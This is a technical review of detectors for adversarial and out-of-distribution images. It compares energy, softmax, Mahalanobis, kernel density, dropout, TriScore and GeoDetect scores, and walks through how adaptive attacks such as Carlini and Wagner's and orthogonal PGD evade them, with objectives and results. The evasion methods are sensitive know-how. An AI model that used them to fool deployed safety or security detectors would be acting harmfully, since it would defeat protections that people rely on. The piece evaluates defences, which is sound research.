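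Botschen (2025) explains in *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* that the energy is meant to be low for familiar data and high for OOD data. The largest logit contributes most of the sum used to compute the energy, so the energy is low whenever the network gives at least one class a large logit.

Suppose a network with the classes cat, dog and truck receives four pictures.

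| Picture | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Label | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 5, 2, 1 | cat | 0.936 | −5.07 |
| Cat, after an attack that stops at the boundary | 4, 2, 4.1 | truck | 0.493 | −4.81 |
| Cat, after a PGD attack | 1, 2, 12 | truck | 0.9999 | −12.00 |
| Selfie | 1.2, 1, 1 | cat | 0.379 | −2.17 |

A softmax threshold of 0.7 flags the second and fourth pictures, while an energy threshold of −3 flags only the selfie. Neither threshold flags the PGD picture, which scores as more familiar than the clean cat on both measures.

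PGD produces logits like these because the loss it maximises is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss is 0.07 for the clean cat, 0.81 at the boundary and 11 for the PGD picture. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the label changes, until it runs out of steps. DeepFool instead looks for the nearest boundary, and Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ at zero ends just beyond it. Softmax confidence is therefore best at detecting the attacks that change the image least.

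An ordinary classifier's energy needn't measure the density of the data, so it needn't rise under attack. Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the usual training loss doesn't determine the energy's overall level. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) argues that adversarial examples lie near the edge of the data distribution or outside it, where density is low and energy is therefore high. That fits the PixelCNN results, in which the low probabilities for attacked images came from a separate generative model.

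Output-based scores also discard information, because the logits are a linear function of the last layer's features and any change in the features that the classifier's weights ignore doesn't affect them. *CORE* (2026) calls this a blind spot of every score computed from logits alone, since such scores can't detect an OOD image with confident logits. Its example is an image of a new class that resembles a known one, but the argument applies equally to a PGD attack.

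Feature-distance scores can detect more, but they have their own faults. According to *CORE*, estimates of the covariance used in the Mahalanobis distance can become unreliable when there are many features. Nearest-neighbour scores suffer from "hubness", where a few training images are the nearest neighbours of many other images, making novel images seem closer to the training data than they are.

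### Sixteen detectors against four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 16 detectors from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that otherwise covers only natural shifts. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning that they work with an already trained classifier. The attacks were fixed and had full access to the classifier:

- the one-step gradient-sign attack and PGD, both with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet
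- DeepFool, which minimises the L2 distance
- masked PGD, which changes one randomly placed square as much as it likes (8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR, 60 by 60 on ImageNet), so people can see the change

PGD and DeepFool changed the label at least 99.8% of the time on every network. The gradient-sign attack did so 59% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93% of the time on ImageNet with a 50-layer network.

The table gives the AUROC of six of the detectors. The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. ASH prunes and rescales the features before computing an output-based score. The two CIFAR networks each had 18 layers.

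| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 | PGD, ImageNet | Gradient-sign, ImageNet | DeepFool, ImageNet | Masked PGD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.436 | 0.270 | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.245 | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
| ASH | 0.312 | 0.245 | 0.002 | 0.700 | 0.609 | 0.085 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.692 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
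| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |

Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 0.06 against PGD on ImageNet. ASH works on the features but did no better than plain energy, because its final score still measures how strongly the network favours some class. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures a distance, did not fall that low but was close to chance.

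The benchmark also included a network on a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet and a transformer on the full ImageNet. The published results for these two are identical to the last digit, which is almost certainly a copying error, so only the results for the other three networks are usable.

In their overview, Lorenz and colleagues mark only the two Mahalanobis scores as even partly robust. They write that both show some ability to detect the gradient-sign attack, PGD and masked PGD on ImageNet. Their results fully support this only for PGD. The Mahalanobis score was close to guessing on the gradient-sign attack, as was the relative version on masked PGD. The energy score did slightly better than either Mahalanobis score on the gradient-sign attack.

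Even good results can leave many attacks undetected. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.845 against PGD but missed 48% of the attacked images at a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images. On ImageNet, it missed only 0.05%.

The Mahalanobis score is strongest where energy is weakest, probably because the attacked images there have extreme features. An energy AUROC of 0.001 means that nearly every attacked image had a lower energy than nearly every clean one. The logits are a linear function of the features, so logits far outside their usual range require features far outside theirs. These extreme features lower the energy, so the image scores as familiar, but they raise the Mahalanobis distance, which grows whichever way the features move away from the class mean. DeepFool leaves the image at the boundary between two classes, where the features may be ordinary, so the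 Mahalanobis score could not detect it.

Lee and colleagues' version of the Mahalanobis detector, which combines several layers using weights tuned on examples of the gradient-sign attack, did much better on that attack. The extra layers probably account for much of the difference, since *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* also reports that using several layers greatly improves detection of attacks.

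In principle, a defender could make use of an AUROC of 0.001 by reversing the energy score and flagging images on which the network is unusually confident. This would detect PGD on ImageNet with an AUROC of 0.999. But the reversed score would pass novel images, so the defender would have to flag both unusually low and unusually high confidence, and the upper threshold would also flag the clean images on which the network is most confident. On CIFAR-10, reversing the score gives an AUROC of only 0.60. An attacker who knew about the upper threshold could also stop PGD a little earlier, when the network was about as confident as it is on a typical clean image.

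### The confidence of the attack

Two PGD attacks with the same perturbation budget and similar success rates can leave a classifier with very different confidence. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.44 in Lorenz and colleagues' experiments and 0.02 in Kalita and Singh's, although PGD changed nearly every label in both. The networks differed, and the step sizes and number of steps may have too. A paper that reports only the budget and the success rate therefore omits the classifier's confidence, which a softmax detector relies on.

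*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (December 2025) compares attacks that cause confident and unconfident mistakes on two networks trained on CIFAR-100. BIM and PGD make the network confidently wrong, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, with the paper's settings, make the wrong class only slightly more probable than the right one. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence and of MACS, the paper's own score, which uses the network's internal layers.

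| Attack | Softmax, VGG16 | MACS, VGG16 | Softmax, ViT-B/16 | MACS, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepFool | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BIM | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| PGD | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

On VGG16, softmax confidence is the better choice against attacks that stop at the decision boundary, but it is useless against attacks that continue past it. Two more elaborate output-based detectors in the same comparison had the same weakness, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56 on BIM and PGD. MACS lost some accuracy on these attacks but stayed well above chance.

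The paper concludes that methods using the internal layers are by design more robust to attack, but the evidence supports this only for attacks that target the output alone. PGD isn't designed to keep the internal layers looking normal, but an attacker could add that aim.

Softmax confidence detected DeepFool on CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.96 in the 2025 comparison but 0.66 in Lorenz and colleagues' benchmark. The choice of images may explain part of this gap. The 2025 comparison used only attacked images whose originals the network had labelled correctly, which excludes many clean images that the network classified with low confidence. Both CNNs were right 77% of the time, and at that accuracy an attacked image at the decision boundary is hard to tell from an ordinary difficult photograph.

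Feature squeezing, a method designed to detect attacks, gave the best results on VGG16. It compares the network's output on an image with its output on filtered copies, such as smoothed ones. It also separated CIFAR-100 images from SVHN house numbers better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.82 on VGG16 and 0.94 against 0.90 on the transformer. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, it did worse than softmax confidence on VGG16 (0.80 against 0.84) and slightly better on the transformer (0.86 against 0.84). So an attack detector can do reasonably well on novel images without having seen any.

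### Is missing an attack a failure?

Lorenz and colleagues class adversarial examples as covariate shift, meaning a change in an image's style rather than its class. In their January 2025 revision, they also adopt Chen and colleagues' rule that a slightly perturbed image of a cat is still in-distribution. They describe adversarial examples as perturbed in-distribution images, not images from a completely different distribution.

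If a cat image altered by an attack is in-distribution, an OOD detector is right to pass it, yet the benchmark counts this as a miss. The benchmark makes more sense as a test of whether an engineer can rely on an OOD detector to catch attacks as well, and in these experiments an engineer mostly could not.

The 2025 revision adds to the definition a requirement that the attack change which parts of the image the classifier relies on. Lorenz and colleagues measured this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the label, and compared each image's heatmaps before and after the attack. Many attacked images had clearly different heatmaps, but DeepFool left the heatmaps very similar for a large number of images, even though it changed every label. The requirement therefore excludes many images that would normally be called adversarial.

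They also propose four levels of testing for OOD detectors:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them. They advise against the gradient-sign attack because it takes only one step.
2. Use other networks and datasets than an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet.
3. Work out how an attacker would counter the detector, for example by approximating gradients through any step that blocks them.
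4. Try adaptive attacks, or perturb novel images so that the detector accepts them.

They want every new OOD detector to go through at least the first level, even if its makers care mainly about novel objects. They include the fourth for completeness and don't consider it the ultimate goal of OOD detection. Their experiments reach the second level. Their results support the advice about the gradient-sign attack well, since the energy detector had an AUROC of 0.88 against that attack on CIFAR-100 and 0.24 against PGD on the same network. Testing only the weaker attack would have made the detector look fairly good.

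### Checking whether the label is stable

Kalita and Singh tested softmax confidence, energy, the Mahalanobis score and two scores of their own, consistency and feature drift, on the same 14 CIFAR-10 networks. Their own scores rely on six mild changes to each image. They drew images at random three times for each network, giving 42 runs. The PGD attack took ten steps from a random starting point.

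| Bad inputs | Softmax confidence | Energy | Mahalanobis | Consistency, all six changes | Consistency, random noise only | Feature drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.583 | 0.914 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.224 | 0.936 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.888 |
| SVHN | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.910 | 0.768 |
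| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.811 |

The two output-based scores detected attacks less well as the perturbation budget grew, while the Mahalanobis score detected them better. A larger budget lets PGD push the logits further, which raises the model's confidence and moves the features further from every class. At a very small budget of 1/255, Chen and colleagues' attack escaped nearly all the detectors they tried.

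Consistency also became less effective with a larger budget, and Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that helps to explain why. Let the margin γ be the gap between the two largest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in the logits when the image is, say, blurred. The blur can change the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of Δ. The clean cat above has logits 5, 2 and 1, so its margin is 3, and no change shorter than about 2.1 can flip its label. The PGD picture has a margin of 10, so a flip requires a change of at least 7.1. As the attack grows stronger, the mild changes find it harder to dislodge the wrong label.

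This inequality also suggests that consistency should add little on clean images. If blurring moves the logits of correctly and incorrectly labelled images by similar amounts, the margin determines which labels are likely to flip. Kalita and Singh compared clean images with similar margins and found that how far the logits moved predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.515, almost no better than guessing. On the 14 networks, consistency detected mistakes on clean images slightly less well than softmax confidence (0.904 against 0.920), and it needs seven passes through the network for each image.

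An attack breaks this pattern because it gives an image a large margin that comes from the perturbation rather than the image's content. Blur and JPEG compression partly remove the perturbation, so the logits can change much more than they would for a clean image with the same margin. Slight random noise removes none of it, which is presumably why the noise-only version failed.

Ordinary noise can make confidence misleading in a similar way, without an attacker. On the noisy images in a standard set of 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 0.38. Consistency detected mistakes on those images better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC, but did worse on blurred images. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence, the benefit nearly disappeared unless they fitted the combination on labelled examples of similar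 noise.

The Mahalanobis score was the only detector designed for novel inputs that was usable in every row of the table. Feature drift was the best score against PGD at every budget but among the worst on novel images.

### The cost of evading the consistency check

The attacks in that table were not designed to evade the detector. In Kalita and Singh's adaptive attack, a weight of λ = 5 on evasion made the consistency check worse than guessing, but only a few attacks still changed the label. They conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep its prediction stable under the six changes, but rarely both.

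The formula for the attack suggests that much of this trade comes from how they wrote the objective. The attack maximises

loss(x′, correct label) − λ · average over the six changes of [loss(changed x′, current label) + change in confidence]

The first term pushes the image away from its correct label. The second rewards the attacker if the changed copies keep the label the model currently gives the image. At the start of the attack, that label is usually the correct one, so the second term pushes the copies towards it.

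If the copies behave much like the image, the two losses are nearly equal, and the objective is roughly (1 − λ) times the loss on the correct label. With λ = 5 it is roughly −4 times that loss, so the attack maximises the objective by reducing the loss, which makes the correct label more stable. That would explain why few labels change and why the attacked images look more stable than clean ones. Some labels still flip because the copies aren't identical to the image, and after a flip the second term starts to support the wrong label.

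An attacker could avoid the conflict by choosing a wrong label in advance and pushing both the image and its six copies towards it. Optimizing both terms would then move the predictions towards the same label from the first step. Kalita and Singh didn't try this, but they did account for JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient, by computing gradients as if it left the image unchanged.

Consistency still helped identify attacks that succeeded despite the penalty. Among images attacked at 4/255 with λ = 5, it separated those the network now mislabelled from those it still labelled correctly with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.50 for softmax confidence. But this comparison includes only attacked images, and the attack had made most of the correctly labelled ones unusually stable. A detector in use sets its threshold on clean images, so a mislabelled image could be less stable than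 the correctly labelled attacked ones and still go undetected.

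## Why do detectors fail when the attacker knows about them?

A fixed attack produces one adversarial example per image. Even if a detector flags it, the perturbation budget usually allows many other versions of the image that the classifier would mislabel. An adaptive attack succeeds if it finds one that the detector passes.

In the line example, all natural points lie on y = 0, and a detector that flags any nonzero y catches every attack, even if the attacker knows about it. That changes if each point has a third coordinate z, which is also 0 for all natural data, and the classifier answers B when x + 20y + 10z is at least 0.5. A gradient-sign attack with a budget of 0.01 moves every coordinate, turning (0.2, 0, 0) into (0.21, 0.01, 0.01). This raises the sum to 0.51 and flips the label from A to B, but the detector flags the point because y is nonzero. An attacker who knows that the detector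 checks only y can instead leave y at 0 and move z by 0.03, which brings the sum to 0.5 and flips the label undetected.

The detector was perfect against the fixed attack, but an attacker who knew about it could evade it with a change only about three times as large. A detector that checked both y and z would be impossible to evade, so detectors don't have to fail. A detector for real images withstands adaptive attacks only if it measures something that every successful attack has to disturb, and many detectors instead measure something that one particular attack happened to disturb.

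### Ten detectors from seven papers

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten detection methods in the first seven papers that proposed detectors for adversarial examples. They used MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with undefended networks that were 99.4% and 91.5% accurate. Besides the fixed attack, they used a perfect-knowledge attack, in which the attacker has every parameter of the detector, and a limited-knowledge attack, in which the attacker knows only the detector's type and how the defender trained it.

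They tried the limited-knowledge attack only on detectors that stopped the fixed attack but not the perfect-knowledge one. If the fixed attack already works, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, and if an attack with full knowledge fails, one with partial knowledge will fail too.

They judged each detector mainly by the average L2 distance an attacker had to move an image to fool both the classifier and the detector. With no limit on distance, an attacker can nearly always fool both, so the success rate alone means little. A useful detector would force the attacker to make changes large enough for people to notice.

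Their general approach was to search for an image that gets the wrong label and a passing detector score at the same time. One way to do this is to treat "adversarial" as an extra class. Suppose the classifier has N classes with logits Z(x)₁ to Z(x)_N, and the detector's output D(x) is positive when it flags the image. The combined system has N + 1 outputs:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i = 1 to N

G(x)_N+1 = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

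For the clean cat picture with logits 5, 2 and 1, a detector output of 0.4 gives the extra class a value of 7, so G labels the picture "adversarial". An output of −0.4 gives the extra class a value of 3, so G labels it "cat". This works only if the largest logit is positive. An ordinary attack that makes G output "truck" therefore also gets past the detector.

The form of this function matters because a gradient search has to balance the distance against the goal. If the goal's value varies by several orders of magnitude, no single weight balances the two, and the search fails even when adversarial examples exist.

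The table shows how the ten methods did.

| Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | Flags 98.5% on MNIST | MNIST distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | Flags 98% on MNIST | MNIST distance rises to 2.31 |
| Detection network on an inner layer | Flags 81% on CIFAR-10, but also 28% of clean images | CIFAR-10 distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
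| Late principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Fails on MNIST |
| Classifier that uses only a few principal components | Not tested | Easier to attack than an undefended convolutional network |
| Principal components of the inner layers | Flags 62% on MNIST, but also 37% of clean images | Not needed |
| MMD test on batches | Finds no difference | Not needed |
| Kernel density of the features | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST distance rises to 3.81 |
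| Dropout uncertainty | Flags 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distance rises to 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of attacks | Distance doesn't rise |

Carlini and Wagner found that six of the ten detectors they tested did much worse than their proposers believed, even against a fixed attack. Against adaptive attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

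### Detectors trained on attacks

Three of the methods train a network to recognise adversarial examples. Grosse and colleagues, who also proposed the MMD test, retrained the classifier with an extra class for them. Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to classify inputs as adversarial or not. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues attached a detection network to one of the classifier's inner layers. All three methods detected roughly 99% or more of simple attacks such as the gradient-sign attack.

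The first two also detected Carlini and Wagner's own attack on MNIST, after training on examples of it. On CIFAR-10, they could catch 70% of attacked images only by also flagging 40% of clean ones. Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks but 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, with a false positive rate of 28%. Carlini and Wagner found this detector hard to train, even after trying several optimisers and starting points, so a better-trained version might do somewhat better.

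The adaptive attack fooled both MNIST detectors every time. Its images had to be only 10% to 13% farther from the originals than before, and less than 5% farther on CIFAR-10. Metzen's detector raised the distance by 34%, but the distance was so small to begin with that people still couldn't tell the attacked images from the originals.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one copy of Grosse's detector on each half, and tested whether adversarial examples made against one copy fooled the other. They did 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at a distance of 5.1 for undefended networks. For Metzen's detector, 84% of the adversarial examples transferred to the other copy, and 98% did if the attacker accepted a 28% larger change.

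They considered detection networks the least effective methods. This isn't surprising, because a detection network is itself an image classifier, and attackers can fool those.

### Signals that came from the dataset

Principal component analysis (PCA) rewrites an image as a combination of directions, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel found that adversarial examples put unusually large weight on the last components, along which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the image border. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a larger square, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the training variance and consist mostly of these pixels. An ordinary attack changes the border slightly, and the detector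 picks up that change.

On CIFAR-10, which has no blank borders, clean and attacked images showed no detectable difference. On MNIST, the attacker can avoid changing the late components. The detector was measuring a property of MNIST rather than of adversarial examples, much like the checks on y in the example above.

Arjun Bhagoji and colleagues removed the late components by training the classifier only on the first few. If attacks depend on the late components, this should make them much harder. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 such classifiers, which kept between 9 and 784 components. The one that kept 25 seemed to succeed, since fooling it took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one that kept all 784.

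However, PCA discards the layout of the image, so these classifiers could not use convolutional layers, and the fully connected networks they used instead are easy to attack. Even the best of them was less robust and less accurate than almost any undefended convolutional network. When Carlini and Wagner used PCA to simplify the images but kept a convolutional network, robustness didn't improve. The apparent gain came from comparing the defence with a weak baseline.

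Xin Li and Fuxin Li instead applied PCA to the outputs of the classifier's inner layers. They trained a simple detector for each layer and accepted an image only if every detector accepted it. Against an early attack, their first detector caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, it caught 62% on MNIST with a 37% false positive rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a 40% false positive rate. Because any detector can reject an image, false positives accumulate, and the full chain rejected 92% of clean MNIST images and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

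### Density in feature space

Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed checking whether an image's features lie close to those of training images with the same label. If the classifier gives image x the label t, the detector computes

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp(−‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ²)

This is a kernel density estimate. The sum is over the training images s in class t, |Xₜ| is the number of those images, f is the output of the last hidden layer and σ is a bandwidth. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would give the highest scores to the images farthest from the training data. With the minus sign, a training image adds 1 to the sum if its features are identical to those of x, 0.37 if they are a distance σ away, and 0.02 at 2σ. The detector flags images with low scores.

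On CIFAR-10, the detector failed against the fixed attack. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density than the original, so the detector rated it as more natural. Part of the reason may be that the detector uses the classifier's label to choose which training images to compare with, so a wrong label also misleads the detector. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat as a truck, the detector compares the image with trucks.

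On MNIST, the detector did catch the fixed attack. For the adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that disappears once the image's density is higher than that of half the training images:

max(−ln KDE(x′) − ε, 0)

In this formula, ε is the median of −ln KDE over the training images, not the perturbation budget. The attack worked, but the average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. Secrecy didn't help this detector either. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, succeeded at the same distance.

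The kernel density detector did best on MNIST and was useless on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner suggest this is because it works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. This is a good reason to be cautious about detectors tested only on handwritten digits.

### Randomness, and an attack that failed at first

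Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The idea is that a natural image keeps its label whichever parts are off, while an adversarial example depends on more fragile details. The detector runs the image through L randomly thinned networks and measures how much their outputs vary:

U(x) = (1/L) Σ ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from one random run. With two classes and two runs, U is 1 − 1 = 0 if both runs give (1, 0). If one run gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and flagged images whose U was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST, with a false positive rate below 1%.

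In their first adaptive attack, they treated the detector as an extra class, as they had with the other detectors. The attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They looked into why it had failed rather than concluding that the detector was fairly robust. U depends on the softmax probabilities, which vary by several orders of magnitude, so the search couldn't balance evasion against distance from the original input.

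Their second attack didn't use U. It searched for an image that gets the same wrong label from many randomly thinned networks, which makes U small automatically. This succeeded 98% of the time. The average distance on MNIST was 3.68, close to the point where people notice the change. Carlini and Wagner call this the largest distance that any of the defences required, but they report 3.81 for the kernel density detector.

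On CIFAR-10, the L2 distance was 1.1, which they describe as five times larger than without the defence but still imperceptible. A standard L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, so even the most effective of the ten methods would not have protected a defender who assumed that budget.

Even so, this is the only detector that Carlini and Wagner don't consider completely broken. Since the attacker doesn't know which parts of the network will be off, they have to find an image that fools nearly all versions of it. This is about as hard as fooling a network whose parameters they can't see. In the limited-knowledge test, 90% of the MNIST adversarial examples also fooled a second network, and 98% did when the attacker increased the average distance to 4.23. Randomness therefore removes most of the advantage of knowing the parameters, but adversarial examples often transfer between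 networks, and attackers can still rely on that.

Blurring the image gave no such protection. A 3 by 3 averaging filter undid 80% of the fixed attacks, but the filter is equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network. An attacker who includes that layer when computing gradients does not need to change the image any more than before.

### Later rounds, from 2018 to 2021

Carlini and Wagner's experience with dropout turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied, intentionally or not, on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which hid adversarial examples without removing them. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, using attacks designed to get around this.

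One of the six was the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). A small change to an image can abruptly change its set of nearest neighbours, so the obvious attack, following the gradient of the LID score, works poorly, but that doesn't make the detector robust.

Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own papers, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, including some detectors. The original papers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, but the attacks were incomplete. An "adaptive attack" can be anything from one extra term in the loss to an attack based on careful analysis of how a particular defence works.

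A year later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) addressed a problem specific to detectors. An attacker who adds the two goals together often makes too much progress on one and too little on the other. For example, the image may fool the classifier with far more confidence than necessary while the detector still flags it. The paper's attack keeps progress on one goal from undoing progress on the other. In tests against four recent detectors, it reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0%, and none of the detectors flagged the attacked images.

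The same difficulty makes the weight on evasion, λ, hard to set. If λ is too small, the detector catches the attack, and if it is too large, the attack rarely changes the label, as Kalita and Singh found at λ = 5.

### TriScore: three signals instead of one

Since each detector relies on a signal that an attacker can control, a natural response is to combine several. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tried this for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on ImageNet. Their score combines three measurements from an already trained classifier:

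- the energy, computed after subtracting the average logits of clean images
- the fragility of the label, based on the gap between the top logit and the next four and on how quickly that gap would change if the features moved
- the consistency of the probabilities when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped

They rescale each measurement by its usual range on clean images and give more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image being tested. They don't use attacked or novel images to set up the detector.

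Gursoy and Mansard first tested TriScore on ten fixed attacks against four networks, alongside 15 other detectors. It had the highest average AUROC on every network, but only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would have had to flag 71% to 89% of clean ones. When set to flag 5% of clean images, it caught only 6% to 13% of the attacked images.

They then attacked TriScore with full knowledge of the detector, using an L∞ budget of 4/255 and 40 steps on 2,000 images per network. In each step, they scaled the gradients for fooling the classifier and evading the detector to the same length before combining them, so that λ set the balance between the two goals. The table shows the share of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector passed, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and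 two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T).

| Network | λ = 0 (fixed attack) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At the attacker's best setting, between 86% and 99% of images were both mislabelled and undetected. The attack ran once per setting, with no restarts, so a more persistent attacker could probably do at least as well.

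If Gursoy and Mansard had tried only λ = 4, the adaptive attack would have succeeded on 15% to 24% of images, less often than the fixed attack on three of the four networks, and TriScore would have looked quite robust. But an informed attacker can always run the fixed attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed one is a poor attack.

The figures for the fixed attack may make the detector look better than it is. On Swin-T, the attack with λ = 0 got only 16% of images past the system, which suggests that TriScore caught most of them. But TriScore flagged only 7% of the images from the ten benchmark attacks on the same network. These results are hard to reconcile unless the 40-step attack was much easier to detect than the others. If so, the rise from 16% to 99% overstates how much the attacker gained from knowing about the detector, because ordinary attacks were already getting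 past it.

Gursoy and Mansard designed the attack only against TriScore, but the attacked images also got past five standard scores, including softmax confidence and energy. With thresholds that flag 5% of clean images, these scores missed at least 99% of the attacked images. Most detectors that use the same outputs classify an image as normal if it has ordinary energy, a stable label and consistent probabilities.

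Gursoy and Mansard say TriScore isn't robust to an attacker who knows about it, and they limit their claims to fixed attacks. But they argue that an attacker will find it harder to satisfy three signals at once than one. Their own attack satisfied all three in almost every case, and they didn't run an adaptive attack on a single-signal detector for comparison.

One improvement they suggest is to combine the signals in a randomised or non-differentiable way, which would deny the attacker a clean gradient. Randomness helped a little in 2017, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated defences that relied on non-differentiable steps in 2018. Such a step would make the attack in the table fail, but that wouldn't show that the adversarial examples were gone.

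### Old signals in new models

*GeoDetect* applies some of the older signals to CLIP and similar models of images and text. It scores how unusual the model's embedding of an image is compared with embeddings of clean images, using one of four measures: LID, the average distance to the nearest neighbours, the Mahalanobis distance or a kernel density estimate. Its AUROC was above 0.99 in many tests against fixed attacks.

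Part of the case for the method is a theorem that an attacked embedding is, on average, farther from a random clean embedding than the original was. But the theorem assumes that the attack moves the embedding well off the clean data manifold, and the argument for that assumption is that the attacker wants to make attacked embeddings as different from clean ones as possible. An attacker who knows about the detector wants to keep them similar, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where the defender most needs a guarantee.

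The adaptive test in *GeoDetect* subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from the attack's usual objective. The attacker computes the score with a different batch of clean reference images than the defender uses, because the exact neighbours in one batch could mislead the search. The table gives the AUROC on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, for attacks that change only the image. The models ALBEF and TCL also combine the image and text in a joint representation.

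| Model | Nearest neighbours, fixed | Nearest neighbours, adaptive | LID, fixed | LID, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP with a transformer | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The nearest-neighbour score fell to between 0.51 and 0.68, and was close to guessing on two of the models. LID did better on three models but worse than guessing on CLIP with a transformer. Both did better on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, with scores of 0.68 to 0.74 for nearest neighbours and 0.84 to 0.93 for LID. *GeoDetect* concludes that the detector "remains effective even under adaptive attack settings", which is a fair description of LID on COCO but not of the results in the table.

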